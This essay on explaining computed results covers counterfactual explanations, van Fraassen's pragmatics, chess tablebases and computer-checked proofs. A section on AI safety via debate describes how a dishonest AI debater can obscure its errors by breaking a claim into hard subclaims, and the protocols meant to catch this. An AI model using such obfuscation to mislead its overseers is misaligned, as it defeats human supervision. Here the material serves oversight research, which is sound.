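Chess seems to support their view. 1.Ke6 could fail to win the 262-move position only if the rules were different or logic broke down. But people can move a piece and look up the new position. The tablebase covers every such variation, yet people using it still couldn't see why 1.Ke6 wins. A defender of the what-if account might reply that an explanation needs a generalization, not just a list of answers. But the rule for working back from checkmate is a generalization, and it produces the whole list.

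The account works better for the roster. The costs could easily have been different, so the account doesn't require impossible worlds, and the gap of 3 between the two rosters gives A a fairly good idea of why one is cheaper.

### Two winning moves

The simple what-if test also has trouble when either of two causes would have been enough. Chen (2024), in *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, gives the example of someone who walks home in the rain and is also soaked by a passing car. The walker would still have got wet without the rain, or without the car, so by the simple test neither one caused the walker to get wet.

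Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition of *actual cause* to deal with this. Roughly, the rain is an actual cause if we can vary the situation, here by removing the car, so that the walker gets wet only because of the rain. Halpern and the computer scientist Hana Chockler then added a measure of responsibility. If *n* other things have to change before the outcome depends on a cause, that cause has a responsibility of 1/(1 + *n*). The rain's responsibility is 1/2 with one car and 1/11 with ten.

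Tablebases contain many such cases. If White has two winning moves, the position would still be won if either one were unavailable, so each has a responsibility of 1/2 for the win. In the 262-move position, 1.Ke6 is the only winning move and has a responsibility of 1. Responsibility reflects how much the win depends on a move, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the move works.

Chockler's group uses the measure in a tool called ReX, which explains why an AI model gave an image a particular label. ReX makes many slightly altered copies of the image, checks how the model labels each one, and estimates how responsible each pixel is for the original label. It then collects pixels, starting with the most responsible, until they are enough on their own to produce the same label. For a picture of a peacock, these might be the tail pixels. Chen notes that ReX needs no access to the model's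 internal workings. The method is harder to apply to text, where covering up a single "no" can reverse the meaning.

Responsibility is less useful for the roster. Seven of the nine costs could each have moved A off shift 2 if changed alone, so all seven score 1. The measure reflects how many other things would have to change, but not how large each change would have to be.

### Counterfactual explanations

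*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes explaining an automated decision with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to be different. For example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Ideally the explanation describes the "closest possible world", the smallest change that would have produced the other result. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works, and the applicant gets something to contest or aim for.

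Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, connect the method of varying a system's inputs with Woodward's what-if questions. They add that the answers can provide causal information if the changes correspond to interventions. An article in The Conversation is more sceptical, arguing that the method reveals only correlations, so a bank that says "your income was too low" may not have explained anything.

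This objection seems wrong about the program itself, because changing one input, holding the others fixed and running the program again is an intervention, and about as clean as an intervention can be. The objection is stronger outside the program. An applicant who takes a second job to earn £45,000 may also move house or run down their savings, and the model may take account of those changes too. Wachter and colleagues say that their method doesn't rely on knowing how such facts affect one another.

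### Why a small change can flip the result

If B's cost on shift 2 falls from 5.01 to 4.99, A and B swap shifts, but the lowest total falls only from 15 to 14.99. Each roster's total changes gradually with the costs, but there is no roster halfway between the two, so the program's choice changes abruptly when one total drops below the other.

Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, give an example in which the best option jumps even though the options form a continuous range. The task is to choose the point in a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) that maximizes a weighted sum of the two coordinates. With weights of 1 and 0, the best point is (1, 0). It remains the best as the second weight rises, until that weight exceeds the first and the best point jumps to (0, 1). When the weights are equal, every point on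 the edge between these two corners is equally good. Someone who wanted the first coordinate to be near zero could either raise or lower the second weight, and the smallest change that works is the same size in both directions.

Ties complicate the idea of a smallest change. If B's cost on shift 2 is exactly 5, two rosters cost 15, and the program may return either. Kurtz and colleagues call a change *weak* if at least one of the resulting best options is of the kind the person wants, and *strong* if all of them are. A cost of 5 is therefore a weak counterfactual explanation for A, and anything below 5 is a strong one. There is no smallest strong change, because any cost below 5 has another between it and 5. A less obvious tie arises if B's cost on shift 3 falls from 9 to 3. Two rosters then tie at 14, one with A on shift 1 and the other with A still on shift 2.

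In *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) prove that, under mild assumptions, any part of the problem that the closest counterfactual changes ends up exactly on a boundary, where two options tie or an option only just satisfies a constraint. A slight further change could therefore undo the counterfactual.

An explanation can also be very hard to find, and finding it can take far longer than making the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) consider a patient who wants to know why a hospital's planning software didn't give them an earlier date for surgery. To check one proposed answer, the hospital has to solve the whole planning problem again with the new numbers. They prove that deciding whether any suitable change exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.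 Computer scientists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, the class associated with most standard scheduling and packing problems. Their own methods found the smallest changes for packing problems with up to 40 items, but took up to a few hours.

Kurtz and colleagues recommend supplementing counterfactuals with a method that takes less computation. The manager can force A onto shift 1, run the program again and report that the total rises from 15 to 18. A then learns what the preferred shift would cost the employer, but not what would have to change for A to get it.

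### When the costs or the model change

A lender may retrain its model while an applicant is still working towards the higher income. Researchers have designed methods to produce counterfactuals that remain valid after such changes. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared six of these methods with two ordinary ones on four datasets. They kept each counterfactual fixed and tested it against eight kinds of change to the neural network that made the decision. The results depended heavily on the kind of change. On breast cancer data, 94% of the counterfactuals from one method remained valid after small random adjustments to the network's parameters, but only 11% did after the researchers retrained the network from a different random starting point. The rate for a method called RobX never fell below 99.4%, but its counterfactuals required larger changes to the input.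 No method produced both the closest and the most robust counterfactuals on any dataset.

An exhaustive search avoids part of this problem. Any two correct programs with the same costs and objective will find the same lowest total, so replacing the software can change the roster only if there is a tie. Schuster and Boge worry that several methods for explaining a neural network could agree and all be wrong, but anyone can test a claim about the roster against a definite answer by entering the new cost and running the search.

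The costs and the objective can still change. B's cost on shift 2 may be different next week, or the employer may start to count fairness as well as money. Goerigk and colleagues warn that optimality can give "a false sense of explainability", partly because another reasonable model of the same problem might have a different best solution.

As with neural networks, a more robust answer requires a larger change. If the manager tells A that B's cost has to be just under 5, even a tiny rise in another cost could undo the result. If B's cost is 4, A's roster is cheaper by 1, and A keeps shift 1 as long as changes in the other costs total less than 1.

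### Choosing among true counterfactuals

The four changes in the table would all have given A shift 1, and so would countless combinations of smaller changes. Defenders of the method usually start by choosing the closest change, but which one is closest depends on how they measure distance. Each of the four changes is slightly more than 3 units, but the change to B's cost on shift 2 is the smallest in proportion to the original cost, at just over 37.5%. By ordinary straight-line distance, moving all four costs by slightly more than 0.75 each is closer than any of the four single changes, but knowing this is of almost no use to A.

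Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They asked what would have to change for a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39 to get an average prediction. The closest answer by straight-line distance was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. When they adjusted the distance for how widely each number varies among students, the answer was 3.0 and 34. The unadjusted distance gave another student an impossible grade average of −1.6. They recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that quantity typically varies, because the resulting answers tend to change only a few things.

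They also suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen with an eye to what the person can change. Kurtz and colleagues make this part of the calculation by fixing in advance which numbers may vary. A supplier whom the World Food Programme has turned down, for instance, can ask how far she would have to lower her own price. This suits a supplier who wants to sell something, but for A it would limit the answer to A's own costs and leave out B altogether. (In 2025 the EU's highest court also mentioned varying a person's own data as a way to explain an automated decision.)

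The law school example shows how a counterfactual can mislead by what it leaves out. When the researchers allowed race to take only its two recorded values, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. They caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, if the manager gives A a counterfactual about A's own costs, A can't infer that B's costs made no difference.

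## The view that an explanation answers someone's question

Worker A and an accountant can look at the same nine costs and want to know different things. On the pragmatic view of explanation, nobody can explain the roster to either of them without knowing what that person is asking. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out the best-known version of this view in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought earlier philosophers had gone wrong by treating explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, leaving out the context in which someone asks for an explanation.

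### Topic, contrast and relevance

Van Fraassen identifies a why-question by its topic, its contrast class and its relevance relation. The *topic* is the fact the person asks about. The *contrast class* contains the topic and the alternatives the person has in mind. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than some other fruit, or rather than handing it back to Eve. "He was hungry" is a good answer only if the alternative was handing it back.

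Sometimes whether a question has an answer depends on the contrast. Paresis is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and most of them never do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club has had untreated syphilis too, there is no answer to why he has paresis and the other members don't.

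The *relevance relation* specifies what kind of reason the person wants. A father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on probably wants to hear that they are expecting company. If the son says that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb, he is being cheeky. The same reply would be helpful if they were rewiring the house and the father was worried about a short circuit.

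For van Fraassen, a why-question arises only if what people already accept implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. Suppose B's cost on shift 2 is 5, so that two rosters tie at 15. A can still ask the choice question, why the program returned one of them rather than the other. But the merit question, why the returned roster is better than the other, doesn't arise, because the two are equally good.

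Once a question has arisen, van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how likely it is to be true and partly by how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives. An answer can favour the topic even if it makes the topic less probable. In one of his examples, the topic and nine alternatives each start with a probability of 9.9%. The answer lowers the topic to 9% and each alternative to about 0.1%, so the topic is now far more likely than any alternative.

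He also compares each answer with its rivals. Suppose a university admits a smaller proportion of women than men, but only because women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. Within each department, the rates are about the same. If Janet applied to history and didn't get in, "she applied to history" is a better answer to why she was rejected than "she is a woman", because her sex makes no difference to her chances once we know the department.

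### Testing "it came out best"

The manager's answer to A does surprisingly well on these tests. It is true that this roster had the lowest total, and since the program always returns the roster with the lowest total, A must be on shift 2 and not on shift 1 or 3. Van Fraassen rates an answer highest for favouring the topic if it implies the topic and rules out the alternatives, as this one does. The nine costs would imply the same thing, but they aren't a better answer by his comparison test, because someone who knows either the costs or which roster had the lowest total learns nothing more about A's shift from the other.

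If the manager's answer is bad, the fault must therefore lie in its relevance. "It came out cheapest" is a good answer if A is asking the choice question and wants to know what events led to the assignment. But if A is asking the merit question, the topic is that this roster is the cheapest, and the manager has only repeated it. So A can reasonably reject an answer that satisfies a colleague who asked in the same words.

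Van Fraassen also uses relevance relations to deal with the flagpole and its shadow. He describes a tower whose owner chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, and he thinks that in this context the shadow explains the height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the obvious reply, which Kitcher and Salmon made in 1987, that the owner's desire for the shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. This seems right. If the manager had a budget of 15 and bargained A's cost on shift 2 down to 6 to meet it, the budget would help to explain the cost, but the total, which the manager worked out afterwards, still wouldn't.

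### What the listener already knows

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) makes the pragmatic view more precise by modelling explanation mathematically as a conversation between a speaker and a listener. In its main example, Bob notices that Alice has a tan and asks her why. He knows that she would have one if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she had been to a tanning salon. Since she is tanned, there are five possible combinations of whether she was in Rome, whether it was sunny there, and whether she went to a salon.

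Alice says, "I was just in Rome!" Bob takes her to mean that being in Rome was a cause of her tan. That is true in only two of the five combinations, and in both it was sunny in Rome, so Bob also learns about the weather, which Alice never mentioned. Her answer would have been worse if Bob had already known about the trip, or had known that it rained in Rome all week.

In the full model, the speaker chooses her words by predicting how a literal-minded listener would take them, and a more sophisticated listener interprets them with this in mind. But whatever the listener knows, "because" must introduce an actual cause. Otherwise the account would accept explanations that only make an outcome less surprising. For example, someone who didn't know that men can't get pregnant might, on learning that a man takes birth control pills, find it less surprising that he hasn't become pregnant, but the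 pills don't explain it.

Under this model, the manager's answer fairly clearly fails to explain the decision to A if A already knows that the program always returns the cheapest roster, because "it came out cheapest" then rules out nothing that A thought possible. "B would cost 5 more on shift 2 than on shift 1" rules out a lot, because A can work out from it that B was competing for shift 1 and would have been expensive to move.

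### One alternative at a time

A *contrastive question* has the form "why this rather than that?" The manager can answer one by forcing the alternative and comparing the totals, as Kurtz and colleagues recommend. Researchers who study how to explain planning and scheduling software often use this method, because people who question a plan usually have a particular alternative in mind.

The comparison also shows which facts matter to the question. If A asks "Why not shift 1?", the cheapest roster that puts A there costs 18. A would cost 2 less, but B would have to move and would cost 5 more, so the total rises by 3. If A asks "Why not shift 3?", the cheapest roster costs 19, because A would cost 3 more and C, who would have to move to shift 2, would cost 1 more. So the first answer is about B and the second is about C, although both questions are about why A is on shift 2.

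The accountant's question is harder to answer because the alternative is *any* roster that costs less than 15, and an answer has to rule out every one. The same search can therefore have short explanations for A and a long one for the accountant.

Not everyone thinks the contrast needs a theory of its own. Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argues that "Why P?" and "Why P rather than Q?" are equivalent when properly understood. One could, for instance, take the fact that A is on shift 2 and not on shift 1 as the thing to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point, that traditional theories can easily accept that people want different facts explained. They would face a problem only if the same answer could explain a fact to one person but not to another who wanted exactly the same fact explained.

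The roster example supports the traditional side. A's interests determine which alternative to compare, but once A has chosen shift 1, the difference of 3 and B's part in it are the same for everyone.

### Challenging a winning move

No one knows a short answer to "Why 1.Ke6?" if the person asking wants to know what about the pieces makes this move win when all the others draw. But people who doubt the move often have a more specific question, such as "What if Black just runs away with the king?" They can find out by playing Black against a program that plays White from the tablebase.

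Whatever the doubter tries, they will be checkmated within 262 moves. Most challenges are much shorter, because every first reply but one loses within 119 moves. To follow the demonstration, the doubter only has to know the rules of chess and recognize checkmate.

A game like this proves only that one sequence of Black replies loses, not that Black would also have lost with a different reply on move 40. A full proof needs a strategy that answers every possible Black reply, which is vastly larger than any one game. If Black had just two replies each time and every game ran to its full length, the strategy would have to cover more than 10^78 games. A tablebase can store the strategy because many of those games would reach the same positions, but it still has billions of entries.

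Someone who wonders why a *different* first move doesn't win can play it as White and let the program defend. This is less satisfying, because a draw doesn't end in a decisive position like checkmate. The doubter keeps failing to win, and may suspect that a better player would have won.

How strongly one game supports 1.Ke6 therefore depends on who played Black. A win against a beginner is very weak evidence for the move, but a win of the same length is strong evidence if the opponent was determined to refute the move and would have found any refutation that existed.

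### Debates about long computations

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems that is based on this idea. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and only one can win. The method is meant to let people supervise work that is too complicated for them to judge directly.

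Irving and colleagues use the board game Go as their model. A novice can't tell whether a move suggested by AlphaZero, a program that plays at superhuman strength, is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, keep alternating between the two copies until the game ends, and count the score. They note that the move is best because of the whole tree of possible games, and that one game between strong players is only evidence about that tree. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that any game of this kind can be viewed as a debate about who wins, though few real problems come in that form.

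Debates in ordinary language would work much the same way. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob replies that Bali is better. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They follow one line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, without listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali.

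Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealized version of this, in which the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one AI system proposes answers and the judge checks them, they can settle the questions in the class NP, roughly those with answers that are quick to verify. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

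One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers 95 below 500 and 74 from 500 up. The true numbers are 95 and 73, so Bob challenges the upper half. Alice must now split her 74 between two quarters, and again at least one of her numbers has to be false. After about ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Doubling the range would add only one round.

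A debate about the roster would be even shorter. Anyone who denies that 15 is the lowest total only has to name a roster with a lower one, and the judge can check it by adding three numbers. With twenty workers there are more than two quintillion rosters, but the judge still adds only twenty numbers. If a capable opponent has every reason to name a roster with a lower total and can't, that is good evidence that none exists. This gives A a justification but not much of an explanation.

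Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to a step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge reads which step Bob pointed to and checks only that step. If the computation is a circuit of about a billion simple logical operations, the judge needs to read only 33 bits, 30 to find the operation and 3 to check it. They prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

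A chess tablebase is already a computation written out in this way. An opponent who thinks it is wrong can name one position, and the judge can compare that entry with the entries for the positions one move later.

### When the debaters can't find the mistake

Both theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues describe the comparison with complexity theory as an analogy, and their hopes for debate in practice depend on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. People have to test whether that claim holds in a given setting.

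"AI safety via debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two AI agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four pixels from 48.2% to 85.2%. This is encouraging, but the agents could only select pixels, not lie about them, so the test was easier for an honest debater than an argument in words would be.

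Later experiments used language models as debaters and judges. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three of them, from 2023 and 2024, as some evidence that debate helps certain limited models check the output of others. It also mentions a related 2025 method for training AI on mathematics, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism.

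Debaters with limited computing power face a more serious difficulty, called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can break an easy question into very hard ones. The opponent may know that there is a mistake somewhere but be unable to find it. In earlier experiments with debate, this happened without anyone planning it.

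Their solution is to change what the opponent has to do. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob only estimates how likely each of these is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate a mistake, Bob wins. An honest Bob can therefore beat a dishonest Alice on average, with computing power comparable to hers. But an honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she finds a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. (An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem. A revision in July 2026 corrected it.)

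Li and colleagues give a simpler method for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is sound because most of the 99 correct papers on the subject support it. If she claims that 66 do and the assumption is unsound, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her. But if she claims that exactly 50 papers support it, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the method's rules, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and Alice loses.

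With these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, on every question and not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can ask for human judgments but can't use anything about how people arrive at them.

Claims that rest on exhaustive search tend to be as sensitive as the claim about 50 papers. A single roster with a lower total would show that 15 isn't the minimum, and one good defence for Black would disprove the 262-move win. If Black had two replies at each move and only one sequence of them led to a draw, an opponent choosing replies at random would have less than one chance in 10^78 of finding it. Li and colleagues think people should distrust sensitive arguments that depend on vague human judgments, but that isn't a reason to distrust a tablebase, because checkmate is precisely defined. Because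 these claims are so sensitive, though, a debate can replace the search only if at least one debater knows where to look, and in chess that debater would probably need a tablebase too.

### Whether anything can explain anything

Kitcher and Salmon's main objection to van Fraassen is that he put no limits on the relevance relation. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) sets out their argument. Suppose the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than some other day that year, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets that day then counts as relevant. With a suitable relation, any true statement could count as the explanation of any other.

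Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen did set a limit. He wrote that only scientifically relevant factors can be relevant to an explanation, and that context determines which of them are. Since astrology isn't an accepted science, he would reject the question about Kennedy without having to judge the answer. Lloyd and Anderson add that Kitcher and Salmon also rely on what twentieth-century science accepts when they reject the question.

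This seems to meet the objection, but it leaves van Fraassen's theory with less to offer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory now relies mostly on whatever scientists currently accept to separate explanations from other statements. That is little help when people agree about the facts and disagree only about whether one of them explains another. In the tablebase case, everyone accepts that 1.Ke6 wins and that the rules of chess are relevant, but they disagree about whether billions of correct entries explain the win. Van Fraassen's defenders can reply that nobody has a theory that does better.

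### Answers that satisfy and mislead

An answer can also be of the right kind and satisfy the person who asked, yet be false. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, come close to accepting this, because they require an explanation only to approximate the truth. They agree that "the algorithm said no" doesn't explain to anyone why a bank refused them a loan, just as "because I said so" doesn't explain to a child why there is no more candy. They hold that an explanation must also suit the purpose of the question and enable the person to act in a more informed way.

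Besold and Uckelman have a good reason for relaxing the requirement of truth. Physicists have replaced their model of the atom several times, and it would be odd to say that the earlier models explained nothing. Stories about Thor's hammer, by contrast, are too far from the truth to be good explanations of thunder, even if they satisfy the people who hear them. But Besold and Uckelman don't say how close to the truth an explanation has to be, and they think nobody can decide for another person whether something is an explanation for that person.

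The chess coach's remark about keeping the knights apart is the kind of reason chess players accept, but neither the coach nor the student has checked whether it is why 1.Ke6 wins. Researchers look for the same fault when they test whether AI systems report their own reasons truthfully.

Even a true statement can mislead in this way. Suppose the manager tells A, "You cost more than B on shift 1." This is true, since A costs 4 there and B costs 3. It is also about the right shift and gives A something to work on. A takes a course and gets the cost down to 2, less than B's. The roster with A on shift 1 now costs 2 + 8 + 6 = 16, but the program still finds one for 15, so A stays on shift 2. The manager could have found this out beforehand by entering 2 as A's cost on shift 1 and rerunning the program.

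## The view that a checked result needs no explanation

The manager told A the truth about shift 1, and A still took a course that changed nothing. A might have done better with no reasons, only a reliable guarantee that 15 is the lowest total. On the fourth view, that guarantee is all A can reasonably demand, because an explanation wouldn't make a properly checked result more likely to be right.

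Doctors often settle for knowing that a treatment works without knowing why. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They knew it worked, and a patient with a headache lost little by not knowing why.

### Trusting a reliable process

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version of this view for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their *computational reliabilism* adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can justifiably believe there is a chair in the room without knowing how vision works. Durán and Formanek argue that people can likewise justifiably believe the result of a computation too long for anyone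 to follow, as long as the computation is reliable.

They list four kinds of evidence for reliability, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation itself. Users can test whether the program does what its designers intended and whether its results match the world. They can vary the assumptions and see whether the results still hold. They can look at how well similar methods have worked, and they can rely on expert judgment.

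One difficulty is deciding which process to judge. Suppose a rostering program finds the cheapest roster 99% of the time overall, but only half the time in weeks with a public holiday. In a holiday week, it isn't obvious which figure A should use. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this "generality problem" against Goldman in 1998, and it affects anyone who relies on a track record.

A certificate largely avoids the problem because it concerns this week's roster specifically. If a program supplies a valid certificate that 15 is the minimum, it doesn't matter how often the program has been wrong before. Only the checker has to be reliable, and it is usually much simpler than the search program. The fourth view is therefore close to its strongest when an exhaustive search comes with a certificate.

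Maya Krishnan questions the demand for explanation more directly in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people who want "interpretable" algorithms have no precise meaning for the word. She also argues that they mostly want interpretability as a way to learn something else, such as whether to believe an output, whether the algorithm discriminates, or what to do when the output disagrees with other evidence. Krishnan thinks there are often better ways to deal with these problems. For example, someone worried about discrimination can compare the algorithm's results for different groups without knowing how it works.

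On this argument, A has to say what the explanation is for. If A suspects a mistake, a certificate deals with that. If A suspects that the program favours B, the manager can swap their costs and run it again. If A wants to know how to get shift 1, the manager can look up which costs would have to change. (Woodward would call this last answer an explanation, so the argument works best against people who want something beyond such answers.)

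People don't always know what to test for. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. But a second system, which produced readable rules from the same records, had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Sending them home could have killed them. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed.

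Krishnan could reply that the project needed a better test, not an explanation. That is right, but the researchers thought of the test only after they read the rule. More tests on records from the same hospitals would have kept confirming that the network was accurate.

Mathematics is a cleaner test of the fourth view because a valid proof can't depend on an accident in somebody's records. If mathematicians have a thoroughly checked proof and still want something more, they are probably not looking for more reliability.

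### The four-colour theorem

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised the question in his 1979 paper *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. Mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, which means reading it through and checking each step. Nobody could survey Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, because the computer's part was too long.

Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians that included a genius called Simon. Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, then begins to announce others with proofs too long to write down. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a method of proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. We have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but those grounds come from experience with machines. He concluded that mathematicians know the four-colour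 theorem partly by experiment, unlike theorems proved by reasoning alone.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs often depend on experience too, since people have to trust their own calculations. This seems right, and human checking can be less reliable than computer checking. One example is the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the familiar stacking in hexagonal layers. *Varieties of Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad 2021) describes Thomas Hales's 1998 proof. Hales showed that any denser packing would have to contain one of a finite number of arrangements, and his programs listed these arrangements and ruled them all out.

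*Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018) reports that referees worked on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture for seven years without being able to check all of it. In 2014, Hales's team finished a formal version, detailed enough for a computer to check every step. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem by 2008, so the best justification for both theorems now comes from a machine.

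Checking a result doesn't settle whether an explanation is missing. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd 2026) recounts a talk that Wolfgang Haken gave two years after the four-colour proof. Haken distinguished the proof, a finite sequence of elementary logical steps, from the demonstration that a human being reads. The computer could have printed the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, he said, "but who wanted to see it?" There was still a demonstration to read, because people had devised the proof's strategy and could explain it to each other.

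### Two hundred terabytes

The solution to the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem leaves much less to read. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c². The problem is whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer in the 1980s and, according to UT Austin, presented the cheque in 2016.

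Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that a valid colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. A computer can check the first claim in a second by going through a finished colouring. The second claim covers every possible colouring, and the number of those has more than 2,300 digits.

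The program started from two constraints on each triple, that at least one of its numbers is red and at least one is blue. It divided the problem into a million cases and then into billions of smaller ones, and it ruled out every case in about two days on 800 processor cores. Each contradiction it found ruled out a vast number of colourings at once, so the search was exhaustive even though the program never looked at most colourings individually.

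The certificate takes up almost 200 terabytes. It is a list of lines, each of which adds a constraint or deletes one. To check a new constraint, the checker assumes that it is false and follows the consequences. Suppose a line adds the constraint that at least one of 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 is red. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. Assume that all five numbers are blue.
2. 9, 12 and 15 form a triple, so 15 must be red.
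3. 12, 16 and 20 form a triple, so 20 must be red.
4. 15, 20 and 25 form a triple, so 25 must be blue.
5. 7, 24 and 25 form a triple, and all three are now blue, which the rules forbid.

The new constraint therefore holds, and the checker can use it on later lines. The checker also accepts some constraints that don't follow from the earlier ones, if it can confirm that adding them won't make a solvable problem unsolvable. For instance, the program could fix the colour of 2,520 at the start, because swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring. The last line of the certificate is a constraint that nothing can satisfy, so if every line passes, there is no valid colouring.

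Choosing the cases was the difficult part, but the certificate can be checked without knowing how the program chose them. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone can rebuild the full certificate. Other researchers later used the proof assistant Coq to verify the whole argument, including the translation of the problem into constraints, as described in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*. Verifying the translation matters because a flawless certificate for the wrong constraints would prove nothing about triples.

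It is hard to imagine a better justification for a claim about so many options. Yet Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and Heule (2017) wrote that a shorter proof would have been preferable. Gamburd quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who imagined someone rich and mad enough to pay assistants to verify a theorem case by case, and said that the purpose of a demonstration was to make this madness unnecessary.

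Without an explanation, the result is hard to extend. Heule and colleagues conjecture that there is a similar limit for three colours, and for any larger number, but they could not prove it. Someone who understood why two colours eventually fail might be able to say something about three. The certificate doesn't help with that, just as the list of 5,040 failed walks in Königsberg doesn't help to work out whether a walk would be possible with an eighth bridge.

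### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. (The non-trivial zeros are the inputs, apart from some well-understood ones, at which the function equals zero.) Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

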